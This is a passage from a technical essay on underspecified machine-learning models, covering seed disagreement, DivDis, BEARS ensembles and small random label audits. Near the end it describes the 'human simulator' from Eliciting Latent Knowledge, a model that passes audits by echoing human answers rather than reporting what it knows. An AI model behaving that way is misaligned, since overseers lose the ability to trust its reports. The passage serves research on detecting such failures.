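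Scoring these stress tests requires labels, but we can count how often models disagree without them. Pairs of the 50 image classifiers disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary test photographs and on 50.9% of photographs from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. In constraint-based training, unusual inputs may not be needed to reveal disagreements, because a relabelling changes the answers on the training data itself.

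*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found the same pattern in a much newer kind of model, a speech-recognition model fine-tuned six times with different seeds on 460 hours of clean recordings. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different speech collection. The version that did best on the held-out clean recordings did worst on Common Voice.

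All six versions started from identical weights, so the seed affected training mainly through the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Most of the variation in how unequally the model treated different groups of speakers remained when dropout was turned off, so the order of the data probably explains much of it. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

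### When every run makes the same mistake

Retraining finds only the solutions that training tends to reach. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explore all possible solutions. If inductive bias leads 95% of runs to the same false solution, five runs will all agree on it 77% of the time. The walking-man network collapsed every time without its extra terms, so retrained copies would all have agreed on a useless answer. When Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompt, probes trained from different random starts also converged on that opinion.

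*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states that if a task has no reasoning shortcuts, networks whose final answers are all correct must agree on the concepts, but that such agreement does not prove there are no shortcuts.

Sampling many answers from one model has the same weakness. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. On tasks from the MBPP benchmark, ten samples from a model all behaved the same way in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. In those cases, the samples all followed one interpretation, so comparing them did not reveal that the description allowed others.

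Larger language models may also agree more with each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different seeds first converge during training, then diverge sharply, and then slowly converge again. Larger models converged again faster, and smaller ones never converged again. Since these models all learn to predict human text, they presumably come to agree on common mistakes as well as on facts.

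### Training networks to disagree

One way around the blind spot is to reward disagreement during training. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which can fit every label by recognising either the animal or the background. The paper's method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled photographs, while a penalty discourages the heads from relying on the same feature. The penalty uses unlabelled photographs in which the animal and background don't always go together.

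Simply rewarding different answers would not work, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another still uses the same feature. The penalty is therefore the mutual information between the answers $a$ and $b$ of two heads, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose the unlabelled photographs show each combination of animal and background equally often. Two heads that both classify by background have a mutual information of 1 bit, and so do a background head and one that always gives the opposite answer. A background head and an animal head have zero mutual information. A further term keeps each head from giving the same answer for all the unlabelled photographs.

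A person labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head with the most correct answers. A single labeled photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to choose the head that classifies by animal.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In the labelled pictures, water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. The next table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Every method had two heads or two networks.

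| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
| The same, keeping the better one | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two independently trained networks hardly helped, presumably because both relied on the background. DivDis with four labels from the new mixture of pictures also did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels.

People can sometimes choose a head without new labels. In another task, each input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the correct label depended on the vehicle. A visualisation of one training image showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph. A person could use this to choose between the heads, but only if they already knew whether the digit or the vehicle mattered.

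DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the competing features don't always occur together. If every unlabelled cow also stood on grass, the head that uses the animal and the head that uses the background would never disagree. DivDis also doesn't always find a good alternative. On a benchmark of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while another method tuned with extra group labels reached 81.1%.

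Unlike labels, a constraint loss often allows a head that inverts every answer. If DivDis were trained with such a loss, its mutual-information penalty would discourage learning both a head and its inverse, because the answers of one determine the answers of the other. Anyone looking for a complete true/false flip would have to add the inverted heads by hand.

### Making a model uncertain where the rules leave a choice

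If nobody can choose between the solutions yet, a model can at least indicate which of its concepts are ambiguous. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, do this with an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions they average. They train the networks one after another. Network number $t$ maximises

$$\mathcal{L} + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j\Big) + \gamma_2\, H(p_t)$$

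Here $\mathcal{L}$ is high if the final answers are right, and $p_t$ is the network's probability distribution over the concepts. The middle term rewards concepts that differ from the ensemble's average, the last term rewards uncertainty, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights.

In the driving example, one network might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another might label both "pedestrian". Averaging their predictions gives each of these labels a probability of one half, while both networks still recognise green lights with confidence, so a user can see which concepts to distrust.

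The next table gives the calibration error of the concepts, the gap between confidence and accuracy. A network that is 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has a calibration error of 50%.

| Method | MNIST-Half, training sums | MNIST-Half, other sums | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69% | 87% | 84% |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| With BEARS | 37% | 38% | 58% |

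The ordinary ensemble helped little, which again suggests that independent runs make similar mistakes. Confidence in the final answers did not reveal the problem, since its calibration error on the training sums was only 2% before BEARS. In the experiments, 5 to 10 networks were enough, but each one adds training time. On MNIST-Half, BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0. If the data contained the four sums described earlier, which also determine 1, the uncertainty about 1 was unnecessary.

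A single network often can't express this kind of uncertainty. As the earlier example of a 2 and a 3 showed, a system that treats concepts as independent can't split its probability between two readings without also giving some to combinations that break the rule. In the task of judging whether two digits differ, a network that is undecided about both gives a probability of 0.5 that they differ, which is no better than guessing. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) had already proved that independence creates a bias towards solutions in which the network is certain.

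van Krieken and colleagues prove that networks with independent concepts can represent a mixture of readings only in rare cases. One is a rule that ignores a concept completely, so that its value is free. BEARS avoids the restriction because an average of independent distributions need not be independent. If one network is certain of "1 and 0" and another of "0 and 1", their average gives each reading a probability of one half and never gives both images the same digit.

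One network can also do this if it assigns a probability to each pair of digits instead of each digit. With a loss that spreads probability evenly over all readings that fit the answer, its calibration error was 6.6%, compared with 55.0% for the independent network. Both judged more than 99% of the pairs correctly. With the ordinary loss, the pair network's calibration error was still 45.0%, so changing the network alone was not enough.

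On a task where the rules do determine the digits, the flexible network with the new loss identified 75.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.9% for the independent network with its ordinary loss. A model can therefore also be uncertain about things that the data determine.

Uncertainty can help decide what to label. On the coloured shapes of the Kandinsky task, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects about which BEARS was least certain. After 50 requests, the network recognised more than 90% of the concepts. Choosing objects at random, or by an ordinary network's uncertainty, gave an accuracy of about 75%.

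### What a small audit can show

One trusted label is enough to distinguish a solution from its complete true/false flip, because only one of the two gives the right answer. If more candidates remain, the bounds on label queries from Takemura and colleagues apply. But most probes are imperfect, so a single label can indicate the wrong direction. If a probe's two groups match true and false in 71% of cases, one random label indicates the right direction 71% of the time, and the majority of 11 labels does so 93% of the time.

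A random audit can also find errors that nobody anticipated. If a network is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, it passes $n$ random checks without a mistake with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

| Share of cases wrong | Passes 20 checks | Passes 100 checks | Passes 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | almost never | almost never |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |

Twenty checks are enough to expose most relabellings of common classes, but they can easily miss rare errors. If all 20 answers are right, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 checks without a mistake.

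The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. If the person checking makes random mistakes on 5% of cases, even a perfect network passes all 20 checks only 36% of the time. A checker who makes the same mistakes as the network is worse, because the checks never reveal those mistakes.

The audit also depends on drawing cases at random from those the network will meet in use. In the speech experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, an audit on the original kind of recording would have missed the large differences on Common Voice. If mistakes on a rare group matter, the audit needs enough cases from that group. Suppose a group makes up 1% of cases and the network is wrong on all of them. A random sample of 20 cases will include none from the group 82% of the time, but checking a single case from within the group will reveal the error.

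The audit should also come after training. Out of 100 networks that are each wrong on 10% of cases, about 12 would pass the same kind of 20-question audit by luck. Someone who retrains until a network passes may have found one of these faulty networks.

Comparing candidate networks can reduce the number of labels needed to find errors. If two candidates differ on 1% of cases, random sampling picks one of those cases only about once in a hundred draws. Labelling a case on which they differ always reveals an error in at least one of them. A random sample is still needed to estimate the overall error rate and to find mistakes that all the candidates share.

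### When people cannot label even a few cases

Some checks are still possible when nobody can supply reliable labels. A solver can test whether written rules allow only one meaning for each output. Researchers can also learn how a method fails on questions with known answers by planting distracting features or using stress tests like those of Canavan and colleagues. Neither approach shows that a particular answer is right for a question nobody can reliably answer.

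Labels on easier questions help detect a false solution only if the network answers hard questions in the same way. The human simulator from *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the answers a person would give, so it would pass an audit of any size on questions that people answer correctly. Retraining the network several times might produce some honest reporters and some human simulators. Their disagreement would show that the training allows both solutions, but choosing between them would require the missing labels.

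Evidence of another kind can help. Epidemiologists can't observe a future peak, but they can study patients to measure how long people stay infectious, which is $D$. The early growth rate then determines $\beta$. For a language model's answer, the equivalent would be a consequence that people can check, such as the result of an experiment or a prediction about the near future. Such a check works only if the true answer and what people already believe lead to different results.
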